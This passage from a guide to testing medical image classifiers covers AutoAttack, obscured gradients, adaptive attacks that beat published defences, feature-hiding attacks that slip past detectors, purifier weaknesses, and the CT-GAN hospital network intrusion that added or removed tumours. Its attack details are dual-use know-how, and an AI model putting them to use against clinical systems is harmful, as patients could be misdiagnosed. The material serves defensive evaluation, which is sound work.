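An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack overstates robustness, because different attacks fool the model on different images. The tester should also save each altered image in the format the hospital uses and reload it, so that the results exclude changes too small to survive rounding.

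AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far. The second uses the same search with a different loss and targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image. The suite needs no tuning, so a developer cannot weaken it by choosing poor settings. It remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which applies it to 1,024 images per model.

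Medical classifiers often need a modified version. The second attack minimises the lead of the correct class over the target class, divided by a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Here $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the model's scores for the correct and target classes, and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th highest score. A model that only chooses between "normal" and "pneumonia" has no third or fourth score, so the tester can use the plain difference $z_y-z_t$ instead. The tester should report this change, because naming AutoAttack alone would not fully describe the test.

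A single overall figure can hide which patients are at greatest risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models on everyday photographs and found that adversarial training made performance less even across classes. Results for a diagnostic model therefore need to be reported separately for each disease and each patient group. Even this breakdown may be too coarse, since groups with similar averages can still contain poorly served patients (*DuetMoE*, 2026).

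Each line also needs a confidence interval. If the model gets a share $p$ of $n$ patients right, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. At 50% accuracy, this is 15 percentage points for 40 patients and 5 for 400. Several images of one patient are not independent, so the tester should use one image per patient or calculate the interval by resampling whole patients.

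### False robustness

PGD follows the slopes of the loss, so it fails when they are uninformative, even if the model is easy to fool. In the linear example from the first section, a change of 2/255 per pixel lowered the score of a sick patient's X-ray from 2.0 to −1.9. Suppose the developer multiplies every score by 100. The diagnoses stay the same because they depend only on the sign of the score, and the same small change still turns "sick" into "healthy". But the X-ray's score is now 200, and its probability of disease is so close to 1 that the software may round it to exactly 1. The loss and all its slopes are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester wrongly concludes that the classifier resisted the attack.

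Croce and Hein found the same problem in a real network. PGD had almost no effect on it because nearly all the slopes were zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant left its answers unchanged and made PGD far more successful.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on uninformative gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, always within the budget that the defence's designers had set. They described three causes, each with a remedy for the tester:

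- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the brightness values. The tester runs the step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. For a filter that barely changes the image, the tester can calculate the slopes as if the filter were absent.
- Some defences alter each image at random, so one calculation of the slopes is unreliable. The tester averages many.
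- Some defences clean the image through a long series of repeated calculations, which makes the slopes vanish or explode. The tester rewrites the problem so that the search no longer has to work back through the series.

Several patterns in the results suggest false robustness:

- A one-step attack does better than PGD, although PGD could in principle find the same image.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
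- Random changes within the budget fool the model where PGD does not.
- Raising ε substantially does not help the attacker.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large ε becomes. With no limit, an attacker could replace a pneumonia X-ray with a plain grey rectangle, so no model should survive.

A handwritten-digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested shows the black-box pattern. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 64%. Croce and Hein measured 30.5% under the improved PGD with the ordinary loss, and 0% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

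The one-step pattern appears in the chest X-ray experiments by Pal and colleagues, where the fast gradient sign method lowered AUROC more than PGD did in three of six comparisons. The models had no defence, so the fault is more likely in the attacks. The one-step images were also much more distorted, which suggests that the two methods may not have had equal perturbation budgets. Either way, the finding that a diffusion model fools classifiers better than PGD should be retested with a stronger PGD attack.

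### Five medical defences against an informed attacker

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, showed how much an adaptive attack can change the assessment of a medical defence. They rebuilt five defences from reputable conferences and repeated the attacks that the designers had used. They then ran adaptive attacks, which used knowledge of how each defence worked, while keeping the original limits on how much an image could be changed.

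The MGM detector flags an image if its features in the network's last hidden layer are far from those of typical clean images. GMM does this separately for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. Ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which also train on altered images. Denoiser builds a noise-removing network into the classifier. RBF adds layers of radial basis functions, whose output depends on an input's distance from a reference point.

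The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For GMM, the figure combines the detector and the classifier.

| Defence | Images | Unaltered | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Lung nodules on CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF | Chest X-rays, any condition | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
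| GMM | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal cross-sections | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

To defeat MGM, they searched for an image that fooled the classifier and the detector together. In outline, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\|r(x+\delta)-\mu\|_2^2$$

where $r$ gives the image's features, $\mu$ is their average over clean images and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The detector's own formula made the search unstable, so they substituted this simple distance, and the resulting images fooled the real detector too. Its AUROC fell from 0.969 under the original attack to 0, which means that every altered image looked more normal to the detector than any clean one.

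The other attacks were not much more elaborate. Levy and colleagues attacked Ensemble by calculating a one-step attack on each network and averaging the results. Denoiser was claimed to protect only against attackers with limited knowledge, so they prepared the attack on it using surrogate models with the same defence. They beat GMM by first pushing the image towards the nearest wrong diagnosis, then adjusting it until the detector accepted it. For RBF, they took many small steps, tried several attack methods and kept the best result for each image.

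The results for Ensemble and RBF are less certain than the rest. Levy and colleagues could not get either defence to work well on clean images in its original form, so they used different networks. They also could not obtain the RBF designers' code. There is separate evidence against RBF, however, because Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the digit classifier it protected to 0%. On the chest X-rays, RBF seemed to make the original attack more effective, with accuracy under attack falling from 62.3% without the defence to 50% with it.

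Medical researchers have tested their defences unevenly. Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, described theirs as the first medical defence to deal successfully with attackers who know the defence fully. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran AutoAttack on adversarially trained models for five medical tasks, and balanced accuracy stayed between 57% and 74% at 4/255. This is a reasonable test for adversarial training, which adds no filter or detector for an attacker to work around. The paper on the DePLe prompt repair leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2024) called their workshop paper a "qualitative study", and it is best read as a warning about how to test, since it covers only five older designs. Buyers of any newer defence should ask who attacked it and whether the attackers knew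 how it worked.

### Why attack success alone misleads

The largest of the recent medical comparisons, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026), covers transfer attacks, which are prepared on a surrogate model. It tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. The tests used seven attacks and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, in 3,500 combinations. Besides attack success, the study measured the total size of the change and two scores for how closely the altered image resembled the original.

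Attack success had almost no correlation with the other measures (at most 0.17 in absolute value). Attacks transferred between transformers 91–93% of the time and between convolutional networks 72–82% of the time. The study concluded that attack success is largely independent of how much the attacker changes the image, and that researchers should report several measures.

The experiment does not establish that independence. The models had learned to recognise everyday objects, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on the medical images. They also counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, including any that the model would have given without one, and they do not report the models' accuracy on unaltered images. Random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time for the nine tissue types, 86% for the seven skin diagnoses and 80% for the five retinal classes. Many of the reported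 successes are therefore probably ordinary errors.

The effect of the perturbation budget supports the same conclusion. When ε grew sixteenfold, the success rate of transferred images against convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. In a test of a defence, such a flat result would suggest false robustness, but here the simplest explanation is that the models were already wrong before the images were altered. The transfer rates are therefore a poor guide to attacks on a trained diagnostic model.

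The advice to report several measures is still sound. In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns rated attacks on models that describe medical images. Two older attacks scored almost the same for their effect on the text (3.3 and 3.1), but the first scored 1.5 for image quality and the second 3.1. A radiologist would be more likely to notice the first attack because it degrades the image more. A measure of attack success should also include only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and it should distinguish missed cancers from false alarms.

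### Is invisible noise the right test for medicine?

Tests with pixel noise are popular partly because ε defines the task precisely, which lets laboratories compare results. But few real changes to a medical image look like this noise. X-rays vary in contrast, positioning, equipment and anatomy. Carlini and colleagues accept that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic ones. They still defend the test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail harder ones.

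Mouton and colleagues offer evidence that the noise test also reveals something about ordinary reliability. They changed each training image slightly so that a trained network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then labelled the image with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A new network trained on it still classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned from the faint predictive patterns mentioned in the first section, so medical images contain them too.

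These patterns are also fragile. Mouton and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images with changed contrast, blur, noise and compression. Adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy on the changed images from 25% to 46% for tissue and from 28% to 61% for retinal scans, but brought no gain for pneumonia X-rays. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 76% for tissue and from 83% to 73% for retinal scans. All the images were only 32×32 pixels. Training directly on blurred or low-contrast images might also have closed much of the gap.

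A hospital should report the two kinds of test separately, as Hesse and colleagues do, because tests that use random variation can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

A tester can search for the worst changes to contrast and brightness without using gradients. Eleven settings of each make 121 versions of an X-ray, few enough to try them all and keep the one the model classifies worst. If the grid is fine enough, this test cannot make a model look more robust than it is. The best test of resistance to scanner differences uses real images from machines that were not represented in the training set. Testing changes to anatomy requires an image generator such as the one Rafferty and colleagues used, and a clinician must confirm that the correct diagnosis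 has not changed.

Which result matters most depends on the threat model. If outsiders can edit files before the classifier reads them, faint noise is a realistic attack and the full procedure is worth running. If the hospital has secured its files, most of the effort should go to contrast and scanner tests, because those changes happen without an attacker.

### A sample results table

The numbers below are all invented and describe an imaginary pneumonia classifier. Its developer trained it adversarially and placed it behind a noise filter. The test set has one X-ray from each of 1,000 new patients. Of these patients, 200 have pneumonia (160 adults and 40 children), and the attacker wants the classifier to label their X-rays as normal.

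| Invented test | Largest change per pixel | Pneumonia cases detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | None | 184 of 200 | 92% (87–95%) |
| Random noise | 2/255 | 183 of 200 | 92% (87–95%) |
| Attack prepared on a surrogate | 2/255 | 168 of 200 | 84% (78–88%) |
| One-step attack | 2/255 | 150 of 200 | 75% (69–80%) |
| PGD, 200 steps, 10 restarts | 2/255 | 136 of 200 | 68% (61–74%) |
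| AutoAttack, two-class version | 2/255 | 130 of 200 | 65% (58–71%) |
| Attack adapted to the filter | 2/255 | 96 of 200 | 48% (41–55%) |
| Detected under every attack above | 2/255 | 94 of 200 | 47% (40–54%) |
| – adults | 2/255 | 84 of 160 | 53% (45–60%) |
| – children | 2/255 | 10 of 40 | 25% (14–40%) |
| Attack adapted to the filter | 8/255 | 14 of 200 | 7% (4–11%) |
| Attack adapted to the filter | 64/255 | 0 of 200 | 0% (0–2%) |
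| Lower contrast, no attacker | Not limited | 158 of 200 | 79% (73–84%) |

The developer can claim that the classifier detects about 92% of pneumonia cases on unaltered X-rays from this population, and that no attack tried at 2/255 pushed sensitivity below 47%. The developer can't claim that it detects at least 47% of cases under any attack of that size, because a better attack might lower sensitivity further. Claiming that it keeps 65% sensitivity under AutoAttack would be true but misleading, since the adapted attack lowered sensitivity much further within the same budget. The gap between the two results suggests that the filter was obscuring gradients that the standard attacks needed.

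The adapted attack shows none of the warning signs. It succeeds more often than the one-step and surrogate attacks, and its success rate rises with ε until it fools the classifier on every X-ray. The intervals also support the claim that children are at greater risk than adults under attack, although 40 children are too few to show how much greater the risk is.

The problem in the contrast row may be the most urgent to fix. Sensitivity falls by 13 points without an attacker, and a new X-ray machine could cause that drop in routine use.

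The table doesn't cover false alarms. A classifier that labeled every X-ray as pneumonia would score 100% in every row, so the developer should also give the buyer a matching table for the 800 patients without pneumonia.

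## Screening incoming images for tampering

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually cannot retrain it to resist altered images, but it can use separate software to screen images before they reach the classifier. A detector flags images that show signs of an attack. A purifier processes every image to try to remove any attack without having to detect it first. An attacker who knows about either defense can plan for it.

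### Detectors that read the classifier's features

An altered X-ray can look normal to a person and still produce unusual features inside the network. A developer can build a detector around this difference:

1. Run clean images through the diagnostic classifier and save the features from one of its last layers.
2. Alter the same images with PGD or a similar attack and save those features too.
3. Train a small second classifier to tell the two sets of features apart.
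4. In the clinic, pass each new image's features to this second classifier, which accepts the image or raises an alarm.

The second classifier can also work from a single score. Kernel density measures how close an image's features $r(x)$ lie to those of $n$ training images with the same diagnosis:

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|r(x)-r(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at $3\sigma$ adds only 0.0001. An image whose features lie far from those of all the training images therefore scores close to zero.

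Early results on detecting tampered medical images were very good. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. With a budget of only 1/255, PGD cut accuracy from 91.0%, 94.0% and 87.6% to 0%, 0% and 0.4%. They noted that attacks on ordinary photographs often need more than 8/255. But the altered medical images were easier to detect than altered ordinary photographs. A kernel density detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against all four attacks they tried, while similar detectors often scored below 0.8 against some attacks on ordinary photographs.

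They gave two reasons why the attacks succeed so easily. Medical images are full of texture, so small changes over a large area can affect the answer. More importantly, developers often use networks designed for complex everyday photographs on much simpler medical tasks, and even a small change to an image can then raise the loss steeply. The same simplicity helps the detector, because a medical image activates only a small part of the network's feature map and any disturbance elsewhere stands out. Heat maps showed that attacks shifted the important region from the lesion to unrelated tissue, whereas in a photograph of a cat it only moved from the ear to the face.

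The gap between medical and ordinary images is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The figure of 8/255 came from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many, which is harder than reversing a two-way choice. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photo classifier with less than 2/255. Ma and colleagues also reported that a detector trained on one attack recognised the other three perfectly, but they trained and tested it on altered versions of the same images, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients. Performance also depended on the detector, and one that measures how tightly an image's neighbours cluster around it scored only 0.648 against a one-step attack on skin photographs.

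### Hiding among normal features

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, worked out why ordinary attacks stand out and then designed one that does not. Take a classifier that chooses between "pneumonia" and "normal". Its last layer gives each feature $r_j$ one weight for each answer. An attacker who wants "normal" lowers the loss for that answer, and the slope of this loss for feature $j$ is

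$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j}=(1-p)\,\big(w_j^{\text{pneumonia}}-w_j^{\text{normal}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the current probability of "normal". The factor $1-p$ is always positive and the weights never change during the attack, so the slope keeps the same sign at every step. PGD therefore pushes each feature in one direction from start to finish, until it lies far outside the range of real images.

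To avoid this, the attacker adds a second aim. They first describe the features of genuine "normal" images as a set of clusters in each layer $l$ of the network. In outline, the attack then solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y_{\text{target}})+\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,d_l(x+\delta)^2$$

where $d_l$ is the distance from the altered image's features to the best-fitting cluster, in units of that cluster's spread, and $\lambda_l$ sets how much each layer counts.

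The table shows each detector's AUROC against ordinary PGD and then against PGD with feature hiding, both with a budget of 1/256.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.994 → 0.734 | 1.000 → 0.823 | 1.000 → 0.615 |
| Distance from the average features | 1.000 → 0.042 | 1.000 → 0 | 1.000 → 0 |
| Spacing of nearest neighbours | 0.996 → 0.732 | 1.000 → 0.491 | 1.000 → 0.493 |
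| Support vector machine trained on attacks | 0.998 → 0.231 | 1.000 → 0.058 | 1.000 → 0.755 |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 1.000 → 0.586 | 1.000 → 0.337 | Not reported |

The hidden attack still fooled the diagnostic classifiers on 91% to 100% of images. The attacker needed the classifier's weights but did not need to know which detector was in use. Where the AUROC fell close to 0, a defender could flag images that look too normal, but the attacker could then aim for an average score.

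The attack first appeared at a conference in 2021, and Yao and colleagues designed Medical Aegis to resist it the same year. They first measured how far an attack with a perturbation budget of 4/256 could move the features in each layer of a retinal classifier. It could raise the average feature by 481% in the last hidden layer, but by only 7% in the first layer they tested. Compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 70 reduced the increase in the last hidden layer to 54%.

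Medical Aegis compresses every image and gives its detector features from both early and late layers. The detector's training resembles adversarial training. At each step, PGD alters images so that their features pass as clean, and the detector then trains on the altered images. In the designers' tests, the detector's AUROC never fell below 0.987, even when the attacker knew its weights and had a perturbation budget of 16/256 and 100 steps.

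The informed attack in that test may have been too weak. On retinal images, an ordinary attack that searches for a very small change lowered the AUROC to 0.923 without using the detector, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well. The comparison is not conclusive because the two attacks limited the size of the change in different ways. Even so, a hospital should want an outsider to attack Medical Aegis before relying on it.

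### Small changes and newer tests

Small changes to cancer images were also hard to detect. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. A PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, about one brightness step, lowered the diagnostic models' accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.7% on MRI. Each pair adds up to about 100%, so the attack apparently reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

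At that budget, the best detector correctly classified 100% of CT images, 100% of mammograms and 90.0% of MRI images as clean or altered. The weakest detector was correct on 90.6%, 67.1% and 86.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the budget doubled, the weakest detector's scores rose to 95.8%, 78.9% and 97.9%. Smaller changes were harder to detect, but they also did less damage to the diagnosis.

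Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on test sets in which half the images were altered. Adversarial training did better on MRI (87.9% accuracy against 74.1%), detection did better on mammograms (76.4% against 66.6%), and combining them gave results in between. The detection figures exclude the altered images that the detector caught. Those patients get no answer from the classifier, whereas an adversarially trained model classifies every image.

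*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detector that needs no second classifier. The software classifies an image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and classifies it again. A faint attack depends on precise pixel values, so noise often undoes it, while a real sign of disease usually survives. The software repeats this eight times and takes the median change in the prediction. It flags the image if the median is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean images. Across three networks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the detector caught an average of 94.8% of altered images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones.

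These conditions favoured the detector. The average leaves out failed attacks and images that the classifier had already misread. When the researchers counted all 624 test X-rays for one network, detection fell to 86.1%, though some of the missed attacks had done no harm. The attacks also stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, which left the altered images just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. An attacker who kept going would get a more stable wrong answer. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that the noise makes an adaptive attack impossible, but they did not try one. The obvious first test would be to average the gradients over many random draws of the noise.

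Work on everyday photographs offers a better example of how to test a detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained only on PGD images that still performed well against four other attacks, including AutoAttack. The evaluation also included an attack designed with knowledge of the detector.

### Ten false alarms a day

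Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 365,000 studies a year, and an attacker alters one of them. The detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a year, staff can expect

$$1\times 0.95 = 0.95 \text{ true alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 364{,}999\times 0.01 \approx 3{,}650 \text{ false ones}$$

That is ten false alarms a day, and any given alarm has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being real. Checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take about 300 hours a year. At the 3.0% false-alarm rate in the 2026 test, there would be about 30 a day. Yao and colleagues also reported how many attacks each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, which would mean 100 false alarms a day.

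The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common:

| Setting | Images | Altered | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, one attack a year | 365,000 | 1 | About 1 | 3,650 | 0.03% |
| Hospital, sustained attack | 365,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 3,640 | 21% |
| Insurer dealing with some dishonest clinics | 10,000 | 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

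A hospital that raised the threshold until it expected only one false alarm a year would need to confirm that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 365,000. By the formula used earlier for audits, that takes about 1.1 million clean images without a single false alarm. The skin test in Ma and colleagues used only 107 clean images, so its perfect AUROC provides almost no evidence about rates this low.

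False alarms will be more common for some patients than for others. Rare cases that stand out when training images are checked for tampering are also likely to trigger a detector, and most images from a new scanner could do the same. The hospital should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for each scanner and patient group.

### What should happen after an alarm

Ten alarms a day are manageable if they do not delay care and software handles the first check:

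1. Withhold the classifier's result and let a radiologist read the study as if the hospital had no classifier. The study should keep the place in the reading list that its clinical urgency gives it. If flagged studies went to the bottom, an attacker could delay a patient's scan just by setting off an alarm.
2. Compare the pixels that reached the AI server with the scanner's copy, or with a hash taken at the scanner. If they match, nobody has edited the image since it left the scanner, and the software can close the alarm. A match does not rule out a physical object in the picture or tampering at the scanner itself.
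3. If they differ, check first for an innocent cause such as compression or resizing. If there is none, retrieve the original for the radiologist and tell the security staff.
4. Record the scanner, user account and software version for every alarm. Several alarms linked to one account deserve more attention than a single alarm.

The system should not return the detector's score to whoever sent the image, because an attacker could use it to refine the next attempt.

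If the hospital has a trustworthy hash for every image, it can check them all against these hashes with little computation and very few false alarms. A detector is then most useful for images that have no trusted original, such as skin photographs from outside clinics, and for tampering that happens before the first hash.

### Cleaning every image

The simplest purifiers smooth or compress the image. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so small changes in opposite directions cancel out. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and stores the patterns' strengths only roughly, which removes much of the faint, fine detail. Both methods are fast and work with any classifier, but neither was enough to stop the backdoors in shared prompts described earlier.

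A developer can also train a network to clean images. In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) cleaned children's chest X-rays with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of their pneumonia classifiers by up to 67%, and the autoencoder improved it by up to 16%, which could still leave much of the damage.

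Ashraf and colleagues report that MedRDF (2022), the method described earlier that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, made existing models more robust on COVID-19 images and the DermaMNIST skin dataset. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of classifying each noisy copy of an altered image correctly, independently of the other copies. A vote among 101 copies is then right about 98% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever answer is ahead, so if the attacker can lower the 60% to 40%, the vote is right only about 2% of the time. A hospital could use MedRDF's confidence score to send close votes to a radiologist.

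Diffusion purification rebuilds the whole image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first mixes noise $\eta$ into the image:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\eta$$

The number $a_t$ starts at 1 and falls as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The aim is to add enough noise to mask the attack without obscuring the content of the image. Nie and colleagues reported that the method outperformed adversarial training on three sets of ordinary photographs. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied the method to a classifier for metastatic tissue and listed the model's randomness as one advantage, because it makes reliable attacks harder to design.

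### How purifiers fare against adaptive attacks

Randomness accounted for most of the apparent protection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 70.6% in the original paper to about 46% in two later evaluations with better attacks. In Liu and Wei's own experiments, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the purifier drew fresh random numbers each time, but fell to 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers in advance.

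Researchers disagree about which figure is fair. A real attacker normally cannot predict the random numbers, so 23.7% is close to a worst case. But a vendor may want the same X-ray to give the same result every time, and the easy way to ensure that is to reuse the same random numbers. An attacker who learned them would have the advantage that Liu and Wei tested.

An attacker may not need a copy of the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight purifiers in front of one photo classifier. They ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 through a small surrogate diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over random draws, and used the resulting images against all eight purifiers. The attacker had access to the classifier but not to the purifiers. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong after purification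 on 500 photographs it had classified correctly without it.

| Purifier | No attack | PGD that ignores the purifier | PGD through the surrogate purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise, then smoothing | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

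With DiffPure or ContrastDiff, an attack that ignored the purifier caused almost no errors beyond those that occur with no attack. Both purifiers failed on more than half the photographs when the attacker accounted for purification. Across all eight purifiers, the average error rate rose from 16% to 79%.

The attack also took only 2.3 minutes per image. A year earlier, *Keep It Real* (2025) had reported an attack that defeated a diffusion purifier but took two days on two data-centre chips. Simple purifiers did no better in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), which tested pictures of web pages. An adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

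None of these adaptive tests used medical images. The closest medical evidence comes from Levy and colleagues, who attacked a denoising network on pneumonia X-rays and saw accuracy fall to 3%. A vendor that offers a purifier for diagnostic images should therefore show results from an attack designed using the purifier or a close approximation of it.

### How cleaning can erase a lesion

Cleaning changes every patient's image, and nearly all of those images are untouched. Take a speck of calcium on a mammogram that covers 2×2 pixels and is 40 brightness steps brighter than the tissue around it. Smoothing with a 5×5 average, the size in the test above, leaves its brightest point only

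$$\frac{4}{25}\times 40 = 6.4$$

steps brighter than the tissue. A shadow much wider than five pixels keeps its full brightness at the centre. Overall accuracy could stay almost the same while the classifier began to miss the smallest lesions.

Diffusion purifiers can make larger changes. Liu and Wei found that purification moved altered images further from the originals. Their attack changed each pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs by at most 8 brightness steps. After purification, the largest change to a pixel was typically about 80 steps, and the total distance from the original had more than tripled. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) attributes this partly to adding the same amount of noise everywhere, which damages normal pixels along with altered ones and can itself cause wrong answers.

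Less noise would preserve more detail but give less protection. When the attacker knew the random numbers in Liu and Wei's tests, robust accuracy was 0.1% after 10 noise steps and 35.3% after 150. The diffusion model may also erase rare findings. It rebuilds missing detail from what it learned in training, so a model trained mostly on healthy lungs may turn a faint nodule into ordinary lung tissue.

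Before using a purifier, a hospital should run untouched test images through it and compare sensitivity before and after for each diagnosis and lesion size. A purifier that made just one in 1,000 correct answers wrong could cause up to 365 new errors a year in the hospital above, while protecting one patient. It is safer to classify the original image and use the purified copy only as a check. If the two answers differ, the study goes to a radiologist, as with any other alarm, and the radiologist can still read the original.

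## Securing the image route and access to the model

An attacker can change an X-ray only by reaching the file or the patient being scanned. Blocking that access protects against faint noise, swapped files and fake tumours added to the image.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped the route an image takes through a typical hospital. A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, usually a Windows PC, which sends the finished scan to the PACS server. The PACS supplies radiologists and any AI server, and may also supply other departments and a web server for doctors outside the building. An attacker with the right password can also gain full control of the PACS through the radiology information system, which handles orders and reports.

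An image altered at the workstation, on the cable to the PACS or in the PACS itself misleads both the radiologist and the classifier. If the image is altered on the way from the PACS to the AI server, it misleads only the classifier, because the radiologist still sees the true image.

### A break-in at a hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested this route in a working radiology department, with the hospital's permission. One night they waited for the cleaners to open the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. They hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

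They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The workstation sent the scan twice, once unencrypted to a web viewer and once to the PACS over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but both copies were readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. Because a connection labelled "encrypted" may not be, a hospital should capture some of its own traffic and check that it cannot read the images.

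CT-GAN is software that adds lung cancer to scans or removes it. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. CT-GAN cuts a small cube out of the scan, erases the middle and uses the network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back, without human help. The version that adds cancer was trained on cancerous nodules at least 10 mm wide, and the version that removes it was trained on harmless ones under 3 mm.

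Three radiologists and the cancer-screening software that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 each evaluated 80 complete scans. The radiologists did not know that some of the scans had been altered. The table shows how many altered scans each radiologist and the software misdiagnosed.

| Reader | Cancer added (30 scans) | Cancer removed (30 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
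| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| Screening software | 30 | 26 |

The radiologists and the software made only one mistake between them on the 20 unaltered scans. The software still found cancer in four of the scans from which Mirsky and colleagues had tried to remove it, although they describe the software as completely fooled.

In a second trial of 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack, but it still succeeded for 70% of the added cancers and 90% of the removals, according to the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%). A simpler forgery, pasting in a nodule cut from another patient's scan, did much worse. One radiologist identified all ten of these fakes but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake.

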